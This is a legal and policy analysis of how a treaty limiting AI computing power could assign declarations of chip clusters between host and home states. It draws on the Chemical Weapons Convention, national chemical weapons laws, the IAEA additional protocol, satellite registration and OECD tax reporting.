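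Allies object to the controls more on policy grounds than on legal ones. Egan found close partners increasingly skeptical of the United States' use of economic tools for security purposes, and some were calling for AI computing power from non-American suppliers.

### Chip origin as a ground for declarations

A treaty that assigned declarations by the origin of the chips would, at least for now, reach clusters that both the host and home states had failed to declare. But one chip can have several origins. An H100 is designed in the United States and manufactured in Taiwan using Dutch lithography machines, and many H100s contain South Korean memory. If all four states applied the American reasoning, all four could declare the same cluster.

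This basis for jurisdiction would also weaken as other suppliers caught up. If T's subsidiary replaced 30,000 of its 100,000 H100-equivalents with Chinese chips made without American technology, the United States could require reports on only the remaining 70,000. Egan expects that China's investment, including nearly $100 billion through a state chip fund, could eventually create a supply chain beyond American control. Strict reporting conditions might speed this up by giving buyers a reason to switch suppliers.

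Congress did not design export controls to inform other governments. US law generally keeps license applications confidential unless the Commerce Secretary decides that releasing them is in the national interest. Under the November 2025 draft, the technical body would forward the register to China, the main target of the chip controls. Since January 2025, the United States has also announced worldwide caps, abandoned them, exempted companies in the UAE and added controls on five other countries. If a treaty register had relied on license conditions, its coverage would have changed each time.

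Export records would be more useful as a check on declarations by the host or home state. The IAEA's additional protocol requires states to report exports of certain nuclear equipment every three months, including where the buyer intends to use it. The importing state must confirm the delivery if the IAEA asks. An AI treaty could require the same of states that export chips, and they would need only their ordinary authority over exporters on their territory to comply. If they reported shipping 100,000 chips to T and T's register listed 60,000, inspectors would know to ask about the other 40,000.

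## What the Chemical Weapons Convention requires when nationals act abroad

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) is the treaty that deals most directly with foreign-owned industry. It bans chemical weapons, has been in force since April 1997 and has 193 parties. Many of the chemicals that can go into a weapon also go into pesticides, resins or flame retardants, so the parties declare commercial plants as well as weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, sends inspectors to check them.

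Under the convention, the host state declares a plant, whoever owns it. Nationality matters only for criminal law, which each party must extend to its own citizens who make chemical weapons anywhere in the world. A compute treaty could copy the criminal rule fairly easily, but the convention offers little support for requiring a state to declare clusters that its companies operate abroad.

### Article VI: the host declares the plant

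Article VI covers chemicals and plants used for lawful purposes. According to the full text in the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament's *CWC*, each party must open the relevant plants to verification if they are "located on its territory or in any other place under its jurisdiction or control". The party must make its first declaration within 30 days after the convention takes effect for it, make another every year, and give inspectors access. The article does not mention the plant's owner or operator.

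The word "place" in Article VI narrows the meaning of "control". The nuclear safeguards formula refers to activities under a state's control "anywhere", which leaves a little room to argue that a state controls what its companies do abroad. Article VI refers to control over a place, and an American company's ownership of a factory in Singapore does not give the United States control over that place. Gestri examined similar wording in Article VII in *Jurisdiction over Private Extra-Territorial Activities under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (1991), while negotiators were still drafting the treaty. Gestri took "control" to mean places that a state holds in fact, such as occupied territory or a military base abroad, and "jurisdiction" to include the state's ships and aircraft.

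The *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1993) does apply an ownership test to weapons factories. Under Article V, a party must close and destroy the factories it owns or possesses, as well as any in places under its jurisdiction or control. The same two tests apply to the weapons themselves. For some weapons that one state holds or has abandoned in another, both states have duties.

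But those articles refer to ownership by the state. No article links a commercial plant to the home state of the company that owns it. A compute treaty that followed this pattern would require governments to declare their own clusters, wherever the clusters were, and would leave host states to declare commercial ones.

### Article VII: the home state prosecutes the person

Article VII requires each party to pass laws that carry out the convention. Its first paragraph lists three duties:

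- Under (a), the party must prohibit people and companies on its territory, or in other places under its jurisdiction, from doing what the convention forbids states to do. It must make these acts crimes.
- Under (b), it must not permit such acts in any place under its control.
- Under (c), it must extend the criminal law from (a) to acts "undertaken anywhere by natural persons, possessing its nationality, in conformity with international law".

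Subparagraph (c) refers only to "natural persons", meaning human beings. Subparagraph (a), a few lines earlier, names "natural and legal persons", so the omission of legal persons from (c) is unlikely to be an oversight. A broader model was also available in Harvard Research's *Draft Convention on Jurisdiction with Respect to Crime*, an American proposal from 1935 that defined a state's nationals to include companies.

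The duty in (c) is also limited to crimes. A state must extend its "penal legislation" to forbidden activities by its nationals abroad, and leaving a plant out of a declaration is not one of them. Article VI requires declarations from states, and a chemist or factory manager cannot make one. The OPCW also counts some activities banned in the convention's annex, such as certain exports to non-parties, but none of these bans creates a duty to report a plant.

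Within these limits, the clause is strong. International law already allowed states to punish their nationals for crimes abroad, and the convention required them to do so. Gestri pointed out that "anywhere" includes the territory of states that have not joined the convention.

The closing words, "in conformity with international law", keep the *Lotus* rule in place, so the home state can't arrest a suspect abroad without the host's consent. It must either wait for the suspect to come home or ask another government for help. Article VII also obliges parties to give one another legal assistance, but this duty doesn't bind a non-party that shelters the suspect.

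### Why the negotiators left companies out

The 1990 working text of the convention had no nationality clause. According to Gestri, consultations had shown that delegations disagreed about how far they could or would punish their nationals abroad, whether people or companies. The 1991 text added a clause that covered only people, and the final version kept that limit.

Gestri called the result a "lacuna", or gap, because companies could evade the convention by working in states that had not joined it. Companies in developing countries, particularly India, had reportedly already sold large quantities of chemical weapons material to Iraq and other Middle Eastern states, and Western nationals controlled some of those companies.

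The obstacle was mostly political. For decades other governments had resisted American attempts to regulate the foreign subsidiaries of US companies. In the 1960s, the US government ordered the truck-trailer maker Fruehauf to stop its French subsidiary from supplying trailers for China. Three French directors went to court, and the court appointed a temporary administrator to run the subsidiary and carry out the contract. The US government then dropped its charges. Gestri found it hard to imagine states that had fought such claims over trade writing similar ones into a weapons treaty.

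Gestri suggested a narrower clause requiring each party to ban all companies incorporated under its laws from forbidden activities anywhere. The clause would cover a company's foreign branches, and Gestri expected no special objections to that. Covering foreign subsidiaries would be harder, because under the *Barcelona Traction* judgment a subsidiary has the nationality of the state where it is incorporated. Gestri left open whether the danger of chemical weapons could justify an exception.

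### An American-owned plant in Singapore

In a hypothetical case, a US company's Singaporean subsidiary runs a plant in Singapore that makes enough of a listed chemical to require a declaration. Both states are parties to the Convention. Singapore, not the United States, declares the plant and admits the inspectors.

Now suppose that a US citizen who works there secretly makes sarin, a nerve agent, with help from a German colleague.

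| What happens at the plant | Singapore's duty | United States' duty |
|---|---|---|
| It makes a listed chemical lawfully | Declare the plant and admit inspectors | None for the plant |
| The US citizen makes sarin | Have a law that makes this a crime | Have a law that makes this a crime |
| The German colleague helps | Have a law that makes this a crime | None based on nationality; Germany has this duty |
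| The subsidiary itself makes sarin | Have a law that makes this a crime | None based on nationality |

Three states' criminal laws apply to two people in the same building. This causes few problems, because the governments can agree on which of them prosecutes first, and one prosecution may be enough. But the OPCW uses declarations to keep count of chemicals. If Singapore and the United States both declared the plant's output, the same chemicals would be counted twice unless someone noticed the overlap. A treaty can therefore allow several states to have criminal jurisdiction over the same people and still require only one state to declare each plant.

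### American law

The United States carries out the two duties through separate laws. The criminal law, section 229 in the U.S. Code's *Chemical Weapons* chapter, forbids "any person" to knowingly make, acquire, own or use a chemical weapon, or to help someone else do so. The penalty is a fine, prison for any number of years, or both. If somebody dies as a result, the penalty is life imprisonment or death.

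Section 229 applies abroad when a "national of the United States" commits the crime, when the victim is a US national outside the country, or when the target is property that the US government owns, leases or uses. The victim and property rules go beyond what Article VII(1)(c) requires.

Two definitions in the U.S. Code's *Chemical Weapons* (2011) determine whether the nationality rule covers companies. "Person" includes corporations, so a company can commit the crime. But "national of the United States" means, as in immigration law, citizens and others who owe the country permanent allegiance. That description fits people and would be strange to apply to a company. So an American company that made a weapon through its own branch in Singapore would probably fall outside the nationality rule.

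A company might have committed a crime in the United States even if the prohibited work took place in Singapore. Section 229 covers anyone who assists or induces a violation, and it applies to all conduct in the United States. If managers in Houston ordered or paid for the work, prosecutors could charge the company for what it did in Houston. A conviction can bring a fine of up to twice the gross profits, and the government can seek a civil penalty of up to $100,000 for each violation.

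The Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Information and Overview of the Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations (CWCR)* sets out separate rules for reports on lawful plants. The bureau (BIS) also runs the chip export controls. Companies send it what the regulations call declaration forms, which are company reports in the sense used for clusters. Information on individual plants then goes to the OPCW.

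The regulations apply to "all persons and facilities located in the United States", except for certain government facilities. They define the United States to include all places under its jurisdiction or control, along with American ships and civil aircraft, so they follow Article VI closely. The parent company in Houston is a person located in the United States, but it does not have to report its subsidiary's plant in Singapore because the rules require information only from facilities in the United States.

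BIS does collect some information about trade with such a plant. Any movement of chemicals between an American site and a foreign one counts as an export or import, even within one company. If the parent shipped enough of a listed chemical from Texas to Singapore, it would have to report the shipment. A company that only trades in these chemicals also has to report, but its figures reach the OPCW only as part of national totals. The OPCW would learn how much the United States had exported, but not which plant had received a particular shipment.

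### British law

The UK's *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* goes further than the convention requires. Section 2 makes it a crime to use, develop, produce, possess or help transfer a chemical weapon, with a maximum penalty of life imprisonment. Section 3 applies this ban to acts abroad by UK nationals, by partnerships formed in Scotland and by companies incorporated anywhere in the UK. The current text of the Act keeps that rule.

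This is essentially the clause Gestri proposed five years earlier. A British company that made a weapon through a branch in Singapore would be guilty in the UK, but the clause would not cover a subsidiary incorporated in Singapore. Directors of a guilty company share its guilt if they agreed to the offense, ignored it or allowed it through neglect, which is useful because a company cannot be imprisoned.

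The UK extended the rule to some places where companies often incorporate for tax reasons. The *Chemical Weapons Act 1996 (Jersey) Order 1998* added companies incorporated in Jersey, and *The Chemical Weapons (Overseas Territories) Order 2005* added those incorporated in each territory it covers. A compute law could use the same method, but the incorporation test would also produce odd results, such as assigning Alibaba's parent company to the Cayman Islands.

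As enacted, the act has another limit that would matter more for compute. Section 11 makes it a separate crime to build or equip premises for producing chemical weapons, but section 3 extends only section 2 to acts abroad. A British engineer who built a weapons factory overseas would have to be charged with something else, such as helping to develop the weapon. Building and concealing the hall could be most of the offense for a secret cluster.

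Sections 22 and 23, which give the UK its powers to collect information, have no clause extending those powers abroad. A minister can order "any person" to provide information, but only if it is needed for the purposes of the convention. A London parent company may well have records of a plant in Singapore, but the UK doesn't have to declare that plant, so the minister would struggle to show that the convention required a routine report on it.

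| Rule | Own citizens abroad | Own companies abroad | Their foreign subsidiaries | Reports on plants abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWC minimum | Crime | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| US section 229 | Crime | Probably no crime without another link to the US | Probably no crime without another link to the US | Not covered |
| US industry regulations | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | None, but some trade with US sites |
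| UK act | Crime | Crime | Not covered by the nationality rule | No express duty |

### How many states have passed such laws

The OPCW asks every party each year which of these laws it has. As of July 31, 2025, 132 of the 193 parties had reported criminal laws that fully covered their nationals abroad, and nine had reported partial coverage, according to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). The other 52 had reported neither, more than 28 years after the convention took effect.

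The number of parties whose penalties fully cover their nationals abroad rose slowly, from 122 in 2013 to 131 in 2024. Including parties with partial coverage brings the 2024 total to 141, but no comparable figure exists for 2013. The OPCW counts 150 parties with full penalties for breaking the convention's basic bans, so at least 19 of those have not fully extended their penalties to nationals abroad.

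The figures are based on what governments report. For the 2025 report, 136 parties replied, and the OPCW generally carried over the others' status from earlier years. It also found that a few governments' answers on this point did not match their earlier ones, and some governments said they lacked a full overview of their own laws. The totals are probably a fair guide to the trend, but a change of one or two states in a year could reflect better reporting rather than a change in law.

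For compute, which countries have these laws matters more than how many do. The OPCW lists the United States, China, the UK, the UAE and Saudi Arabia among the states whose laws cover every basic measure, including crimes by nationals abroad. Bahrain's and Kuwait's laws cover only some of the measures, and the list doesn't specify which.

### Prosecutions

The OPCW's figures count laws and don't measure how often prosecutors use them. The best-known case under section 229, *Bond v. United States*, had no foreign element. A Pennsylvania woman had put irritant chemicals on a rival's mailbox, car door and doorknob. In 2014 the Supreme Court reversed her conviction because it did not read the statute as covering an ordinary local assault.

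Frans van Anraat's case is much closer to the situation Article VII addresses. In the 1980s, van Anraat, a Dutch trader, sold Iraq large amounts of thiodiglycol, which Iraq used to make mustard gas. Dutch courts convicted him of complicity in war crimes, and in 2009 the Supreme Court set his sentence at 16 and a half years. The convention did not exist when he made the sales, so prosecutors relied on the Dutch law on war crimes. The case shows that a state can convict a citizen at home for supplying a weapons program abroad, but it doesn't show Article VII being applied.

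A home state may also have to wait years before it can arrest a national who acts abroad. Van Anraat moved to Iraq in 1989 and stayed until 2003, and Dutch police arrested him only after he had returned to the Netherlands.

Prosecutors have an easier task when the conduct starts in their own country. In 2019 an Antwerp court convicted three Belgian companies for shipping chemicals to Syria without the required licenses. Because the shipments left from Belgium, the court could convict companies without relying on a nationality rule.

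### A crime of running a forbidden cluster abroad

A compute treaty could copy Article VII(1)(c) almost word for word. Each party would extend its criminal law to its nationals who built, ran or concealed a forbidden cluster anywhere. If a citizen of H ran 200 H100s in a basement in T and hid them from T's government, H could prosecute that citizen on the legal basis that the CWC's 193 parties have already accepted.

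Defining the crime would take more care for compute than for chemical weapons. Sarin in a private workshop is illegal almost regardless of the paperwork, but under the November 2025 draft agreement, the legality of 200 H100s may depend on whether they are in a declared, monitored facility. An engineer may not know whether a ministry has registered the chips, and can't file the declaration on the state's behalf. The offense would therefore have to be something the engineer does, such as hiding chips from inspectors, falsifying a company report or starting a banned training run. Section 229's requirement that a person act "knowingly" would suit compute, as would the UK act's defense to some charges for people who had no reason to suspect that they were dealing with a weapon.

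Local law could also conflict with the engineer's duties to H. Gestri cites the legal scholar Ian Brownlie's principle that a state should not force its nationals abroad to break the law of the place where they live. If T made it a crime to disclose details of its data centers, a citizen of H with a duty to report them would risk prison in one country or the other. A ban on working at a forbidden cluster is easier to obey, because the engineer can resign.

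Even a well-drafted criminal law would leave important gaps. If 40 technicians ran the cluster and only five came from H, the company could replace those five. Extending the law to companies incorporated in H, as the UK does with its own companies, would cover a branch but not the subsidiary in the earlier example. Punishment may also come late. Van Anraat was arrested more than 15 years after his sales, whereas a very large cluster could take only hours to pass the level of training that the November draft bans.

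### The case for a home-state declaration

The CWC does not require a company's home state to declare the company's plants abroad. The negotiators discussed companies, left them out of the nationality clause, and based industrial declarations on where a plant is located. This is fairly good evidence of what states would accept in the early 1990s. It is weaker evidence of what they could accept for compute, because the dispute over companies was about criminal punishment, and reporting is a much lighter burden.

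The best argument for going further is that H cannot easily prosecute somebody for running an undeclared cluster in T without knowing which clusters are supposed to exist there. In a chemical weapons case, the prosecutor can prove the crime from the weapon, but here the prosecutor would also need a list of those clusters. A treaty that made H punish its nationals would therefore give H a strong reason to require its companies to report their clusters abroad.

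Clusters also differ from chemical plants in ways that favor the home state. A chemical plant needs workers on site, but a company can run much of a data center from its headquarters. Some of the operation and most of the records may therefore already be within H's territorial jurisdiction. Gestri's gap would also be much larger for compute, since companies run nearly all large clusters and would be left out if the treaty's nationality rules covered only people.

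States have looked past a subsidiary's separate nationality. In *Barcelona Traction*, the International Court of Justice noted that national courts sometimes do so "to prevent the evasion of legal requirements or obligations", and that the practice could play a similar role in international law. In 1979 Sweden banned investment in South Africa, including by foreign subsidiaries of Swedish companies, and Denmark adopted similar legislation.

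The argument shows that H needs the information, but H could get it without making a second declaration. T could declare the cluster, and the treaty body could share the entry with H, which would compare it with the parent company's report. The November draft would already forward every register to the United States and China. Other home states would have no such access unless negotiators added it. A separate declaration by H would be most valuable where T's entry was missing or hard to trust.

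If negotiators added a home-state duty, national law might need less change than they fear. The UK minister's power to demand information from "any person" doesn't cover routine reports on foreign plants, mainly because the convention doesn't require them. If a compute treaty required them, the same wording would let the minister ask a London parent company for the serial numbers of its chips in Abu Dhabi.

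## When two states could declare the same cluster

A double declaration occurs when two states list the same cluster in the registers they send to the treaty body, which may then count it twice. Two company reports about one site don't have this effect, because they go only to national governments. In the example of H and T, the parent might report the subsidiary's 100,000 H100-equivalents to H's government while the subsidiary reports them to T's. If only T declares the cluster, the treaty body receives one entry, and H has the parent's report to check it against.

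The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids double declarations of commercial plants by requiring only the host state to declare them. For some weapons and for trade in chemicals, however, it requires two states to report and leaves the OPCW to compare their reports. Satellite treaties and corporate tax rules instead require only one state or company to report.

### Counting a cluster twice or not at all

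Of the 1.2 million units in H and T, 100,000 are in the shared cluster. The two registers add up to 1.3 million if both states declare the cluster, and to 1.1 million if each leaves it to the other. Both errors are about 8%, but omitting the cluster is worse for verification.

If H and T both declare the same cluster, the duplicate entry still directs inspectors to a real building. The treaty body can usually find the overlap from the declarations alone, because both entries give the same location and should list the same serial numbers. If neither state declares the cluster, somebody has to find the building by other means, and H and T can then each argue that the other was required to declare it.

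Double counting can also hide undeclared units. Suppose both states declare the shared cluster of 100,000 units, while T's own firms conceal 100,000 of their 200,000 units. H's register shows 1,000,000 units and T's shows 200,000. The sum is 1.2 million, which is the number of units that exist, so a treaty body that compared it with chip makers' sales records would find no gap. The body would have to remove duplicates before checking the total.

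The surplus matters even more if a treaty limits how much computing power each state may have. Suppose the treaty caps H at 950,000 units and T at 250,000, for a total of 1.2 million.

| Who declares the shared cluster | H, cap 950,000 | T, cap 250,000 |
|---|---|---|
| T only | 900,000, within the cap | 300,000, over |
| H only | 1,000,000, over | 200,000, within the cap |
| Both | 1,000,000, over | 300,000, over |
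| Neither | 900,000, within the cap | 200,000, within the cap |

If both states declare the same cluster, both appear to break a treaty that caps compute, even though their combined compute is within the total it allows. If neither declares it, both appear to comply, so each government has a motive to insist that the cluster is the other's. A treaty with caps should therefore specify which state's cap a cluster counts toward, regardless of which state declares it.

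### Weapons held on another state's territory

A state may have another state's chemical weapons on its territory, for example at a foreign military base. OPCW's *Article III* requires the host to report weapons that another state owns and possesses if they are in a place under another state's jurisdiction or control. If the owner is a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention, it must declare them too, because each party must declare all the chemical weapons it owns or possesses.

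To prevent double counting, the drafters had the host leave foreign weapons out of its inventory of weapons under its own jurisdiction or control and report them separately. A compute register could use the same layout. T would list its own firms' 200,000 units in one column and the 100,000 foreign-operated units in another, so the treaty body would know to check for a matching entry from H before adding up the totals.

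The host's report must be as detailed as the owner's, with coordinates, a site diagram and an inventory. A host can hardly compile these for a base that its officials may not enter. The verification rules, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Destruction of Chemical Weapons and Its Verification Pursuant to Article IV*, therefore make the host responsible for "appropriate arrangements with the other State" to ensure the declarations are made. If the host can't provide the information, it must explain why. Acts Online's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and its Verification* contains a parallel rule for weapons factories, which resemble data centers more than stockpiles do.

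The convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* also defines the "Host State" separately from the "Inspected State Party", and both can send escorts with the inspectors. H could therefore be responsible for the equipment while T's officials accompanied the inspectors on T's territory.

The duty to arrange the declaration or explain why there is none would be useful for compute, because one named state has to act even when it lacks the information. But the rule covers weapons that belong to a state, so it would apply to a company's cluster only by analogy. States have probably also had little practice with the rule. The United States removed its chemical weapons from West Germany in 1990, seven years before the convention took effect.

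### China and Japan count the same weapons

Japanese forces left large numbers of chemical weapons in China at the end of the Second World War. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) classes weapons as abandoned if a state left them on another state's territory after January 1, 1925, without that state's consent. Both states must declare them.

The OPCW gives the two states separate sets of forms. According to *Abandoned Chemical Weapons* (2008), part of the OPCW's declarations handbook, each state describes every location and gives its coordinates to the nearest second of latitude and longitude. One second of latitude is about 30 meters, so the OPCW can usually tell when two entries describe the same pit. A state that later discovers more weapons has 180 days to report them.

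The OPCW then inspects the weapons and, if necessary, establishes who left them there. Under the rules in FAS's *Old Chemical Weapons and Abandoned Chemical Weapons*, both states receive the OPCW's report, and either can raise an objection with its Executive Council.

By the end of 2024, China had declared 153,677 items and Japan 153,665, a difference of 12 (OPCW, 2025). The OPCW lists the two counts side by side without adding them, and gives a single figure, 118,620, for the items destroyed.

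The match is impressive, but the two counts are probably not independent. China and Japan cooperate on digging up the weapons and held two joint meetings with the OPCW in 2024, so their officials may often be counting the same shells together. Japan must also pay for the destruction, which gives China a reason to report every item and Japan a reason to check the list. A compute treaty would give T no comparable reward for reporting a foreign company's cluster.

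Matching declarations are also rare. Four states have reported abandoned weapons on their territory, but only Japan has reported leaving any in another state, so the OPCW has no second declaration to compare with those of the other three hosts. Under the convention, if nobody can identify the state that left the weapons, or if that state is not a party, the host still declares them and may ask the OPCW and other parties for help in destroying them. A compute treaty that relied on two declarations would need a similar rule for cases where only one state declares.

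### Importers and exporters often disagree

Schedule 3 of the CWC includes many chemicals that industry trades in bulk. The *Regime for Schedule 3 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals* requires each party to declare its yearly imports and exports of Schedule 3 chemicals, broken down by chemical and country. The OPCW can then compare the exporter's declaration with the importer's.

The declarations for 2023 listed 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals above the reporting thresholds, and the figures for 567 of them, about 70%, didn't match. These discrepancies involved 89 states. The rate has barely changed since 2019, for which the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* reports discrepancies in 581 of 817 transfers, or 71%.

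Declarations of Schedule 1 transfers match much better. States declared only 29 transfers for 2023, and both the sender and the receiver had notified and declared 28 of them.

| What both states report | Unit they report | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned weapons in China | Items at each location | 153,677 and 153,665 |
| Schedule 1 transfers | Each shipment, normally with 30 days' notice | Both sides declared 28 of 29 |
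| Schedule 2 and 3 transfers above the thresholds | Yearly total for each chemical and country | 240 of 807 without a discrepancy |

The most likely explanation is that two governments can match a particular shipment or shell more easily than a yearly total. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because governments also watch a few shipments of nerve agent more closely than thousands of tonnes of industrial chemicals. But a treaty that required H to declare "units operated in T" and T to declare "units operated by H's companies" would probably reproduce the 70%, whereas entries for individual clusters should match more often.

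Discrepancies usually have ordinary causes and rarely mean that somebody is making a weapon. OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) lists several of these causes. Officials enter liters instead of kilograms, or confuse 1.5 tonnes with 1,500 because countries use commas differently. An exporter may name a country that the goods only passed through, and a government may not know what has arrived in a free trade zone under its own jurisdiction. Saudi Arabia could similarly be unaware of what has arrived in a data hub on its territory that is under foreign law.

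Timing causes errors even when both sides are careful. If a shipment leaves in December and arrives in January, the exporter declares it in one year and the importer in the next, which creates a discrepancy in both years. The OPCW deducts such shipments once a state has identified them. Chips that change hands between two states' reporting dates would cause the same problem.

Different thresholds are harder to fix. In one of the OPCW's examples, the exporting country counts mixtures with a lower concentration of a chemical than the importing country does, so it declares 25.8 tonnes while the importer declares 21, although neither has broken a rule. In another, a government ignores companies that each trade less than the threshold, even though their combined trade exceeds it. A compute regulator could make the same mistake with three companies that each own ten H100s in the same hall. If the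 companies network the chips to work on one task, the 30 chips form a cluster that exceeds the November draft's threshold of 16, but no company owns enough of them to have to report on its own.

When the OPCW finds a discrepancy, it writes to the states concerned. They can correct their declarations or explain the difference. A state can also reply that it has checked its figures and found no error, and the discrepancy may then remain. Comparing two declarations shows that at least one record needs attention, but not which one.

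The comparison also can't happen until the slower government files. Only 72 states filed their 2025 declarations by the deadline of March 31, 2026, according to OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). A year earlier, 76 had filed on time, and another 25 followed over the next 12 months. Kuwait filed its 2024 declaration almost exactly a year late. The UAE filed on time in 2025 but was not on the list of on-time filers in 2026. The OPCW gives no reason, though Iran was attacking the UAE in March 2026. Under the November draft, registers would be due at least every 90 days, so a year's delay would leave the treaty body about four registers behind.

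### Research that two states must describe

Double reporting does less harm when nobody needs a total. For example, two states could report the same nuclear research under Article 2 of the IAEA's model additional protocol. A state must declare certain research that it backs, wherever the work takes place. It must also make every reasonable effort to report research on its own territory that it does not back, if the work concerns a sensitive subject such as uranium enrichment.

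Suppose H's government pays a private laboratory in T to study enrichment. H must declare the project because it provides the money. T must try to report it because the laboratory is in T and T's government is not involved. The IAEA may therefore receive two descriptions of the same laboratory.

This overlap causes no accounting error because both paragraphs concern research without nuclear material. The reports describe the work and its location, and contain no quantities to add up. Safeguards agreements normally make the host state responsible for accounting for the nuclear material itself. A compute treaty could divide its reports in a similar way. Only one state's hardware entry would count toward the total, but both states could describe a training run, though the home state might have concerns about sharing a company's code.

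The research clause applies only when a government is involved, so drafters would have to add company control as a separate ground for declaration to cover most foreign clusters.

### One register for each satellite

The Registration Convention (1975), which covers objects launched into space, allows only one state to register each object. Several states may qualify as a launching state: the one that launches the object, one that procures the launch, and the one whose territory or facility the launch uses. Article II requires them to decide together which one will register the object. The chosen state then reports the object and the names of all the launching states to the United Nations.

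H and T could make the same choice for a cluster before its first chips arrive. But the convention sets no deadline for the decision and has no default if the states disagree. A compute treaty would need both a deadline and a default, because a dispute between two ministries could otherwise leave a running cluster unregistered.

The convention also works poorly when a satellite is sold, because only a launching state can register it. When the UK returned Hong Kong to China in 1997, the UK removed four satellites owned by Hong Kong companies from its register and China added them to its own. China could do this because Chinese rockets had launched all four, which made China a launching state too. If a satellite's new owner comes from a country that had no part in the launch, the convention provides no way to transfer the registration to that country. Large companies buy and sell data centers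 often enough that a compute treaty would need a rule for sales from the start.

### Tax reports with a fallback

Tax authorities have built a fallback into a system that otherwise relies on the home state. In 2015 the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, published rules for country-by-country reporting, in which multinational groups tell tax authorities where they earn their profits and pay their taxes. Many countries have since adopted the rules, which cover groups with yearly revenue of at least €750 million.

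The group's ultimate parent files one report with its own tax authority, normally within 12 months of the end of the financial year. The report lists revenue, profit, tax, employees and tangible assets for each country. The parent's tax authority then sends it to the authorities of other countries where the group operates, if they have agreed to exchange such reports.

A host country can require a local subsidiary to file the report in three situations:

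- The parent's country does not require the parent to file.
- The two countries have a tax treaty that permits exchange but no working agreement to exchange these reports.
- The parent's country has an agreement but persistently fails to send the reports.

The group can usually avoid local filing by choosing another of its companies, in a country that does exchange the reports, to file in the parent's place. Subsidiaries generally also have to tell their own tax authority which company will file and where, so that the authority knows whose report to expect and when to ask for one.

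A compute treaty could adopt the tax rules' notice and triggers but reverse the order, so that the host state declares first and the home state is the fallback. The tax rules start with the parent company because it prepares the group's accounts. For a cluster, the host state is the better starting point because it can open the building to inspectors.

Country-by-country reports have two weaknesses that drafters should not copy. They arrive a year after the financial year ends, which is far too slow for tracking chips. They are also based on the group's consolidated accounts, so if two companies each own half of a joint venture and neither consolidates it, the venture may appear in neither group's report.

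### Four rules for compute

A treaty could make only the host state declare, or only the home state. It could require both to declare under a shared cluster identifier, or make the host declare first and the home state step in if it fails. No AI treaty in force contains any of these rules, so they can only be tested on hypothetical cases. In the three below, all the states are parties:

- **Joint venture:** companies from H and U each own half of a company in T, which runs a cluster of 100,000 units there.
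- **Sale:** on July 1 an H company sells its subsidiary in T, with a cluster of 100,000 units, to a company from U.
- **Linked cluster:** an H company runs 70,000 units in T and 30,000 in U as one cluster.

| Rule | Joint venture | Sale | Linked cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host only | T declares 100,000 | T still declares 100,000 | T declares 70,000 and U declares 30,000, with a cross-reference |
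| Home only | Nobody, or both H and U, depending on the ownership test | H's duty ends and U's begins, possibly with a gap | H declares 100,000 in one entry |
| Both, with a shared identifier | T, H and U file, and the treaty body counts 100,000 once | The identifier stays the same while U replaces H | All three states file under one cluster number with two site numbers |
| Host first, home as fallback | T declares; H and U agree which of them is the fallback | T declares; U replaces H as the fallback | T and U declare their parts; H fills in a missing site |

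A host-only rule needs the fewest new arrangements, namely a competent authority in each host state and a way to cross-reference linked sites. It gives the correct total in all three cases. However, it creates no second record, so if T's officials miss 5,000 chips, no other state's register will show the omission, and export records may be the only check.

If only the home state declares a cluster, the treaty must define a company's nationality and settle cases of shared control. If control means more than half the votes, neither H nor U controls the joint venture, and nobody declares it. If any shareholding is enough, both declare it and the total rises to 200,000. The two states could declare 50,000 each, which would give the right sum, but neither could tell an inspector which half of the chips it had declared. It would be simpler for the two states to choose one of them to declare the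 cluster, as states do for satellites.

Suppose that after the sale, H updates its register on July 2 and removes the cluster. U last updated its own register on June 30 and has until September 28 to update it again. The cluster could then be in neither register for 88 days without either state missing a deadline. The 14 days' notice in the November draft would not help, because it applies to moving chips, not to selling the company that owns them. H should have to keep the entry until U has filed one, even if both registers briefly list the cluster.

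Home declaration works best for the linked cluster. H can report all 100,000 units in one entry, so the treaty body sees the cluster's full size at once. Under the host-only rule, the treaty body would have to add the two parts together itself.

Both states could declare the cluster under a shared identifier. The treaty body would issue a number when a state first registers a cluster, and the operator would have to quote it in every company report. The OPCW already does something similar after states have submitted their declarations, giving each trade discrepancy a code that states use in emails in place of the other country's name. For clusters, the treaty body should issue the number before the two declarations arrive.

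A number alone would not prevent every mistake, because an operator might obtain one from each government or divide one cluster into two. The serial numbers in the register would give a second way to match entries, and both states would have to report the cluster as it stood on the same date. The treaty would also need a rule for conflicting figures. If T declared 95,000 units and H declared 100,000, the body could use the higher figure until inspectors visited, so that neither government would gain by underreporting.

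In the H and T example, matching entries would be weaker evidence than in the chemical trade, where the importer and exporter are often separate companies with their own records. The parent and subsidiary might copy both company reports from the same spreadsheet. A match would then show only that they had copied it correctly, unless T also checked customs records or H compared the report with the parent's purchases.

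Paired reporting also takes a lot of work. The OPCW listed 5,502 declarable industrial facilities at the end of 2024, and a threshold of 16 H100s could cover many more clusters than that. A treaty could require the second declaration only for clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents, the size that the November draft schedules for the first day.

Under a host-first rule, the host state declares the cluster, and the parent company's home state declares it only if the host state does not. This would usually produce one declaration, which avoids double counting and limits paperwork. The rule needs a clear trigger, such as the absence of the host state's entry on the due date, and someone has to tell the home state when that happens. The home state also needs the information in advance, because the fallback may take months if the parent company starts its inventory only after the host state has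 failed to declare.

Even with good records, waiting for H to step in would be slow. If a cluster starts up the day after T files its register, T has about 90 days to include it in the next one, and H might then have 30 days to step in. The cluster could run for 120 days before anyone declared it, although 100,000 H100s need less than three hours to pass the banned level of training. Host-only declaration has much the same delay even when the host complies, so the treaty would need a separate duty to report large clusters before they start. For the linked cluster, the trigger should also apply to each site separately. If U omitted its 30,000 units, H would add only those, not the 70,000 in T.

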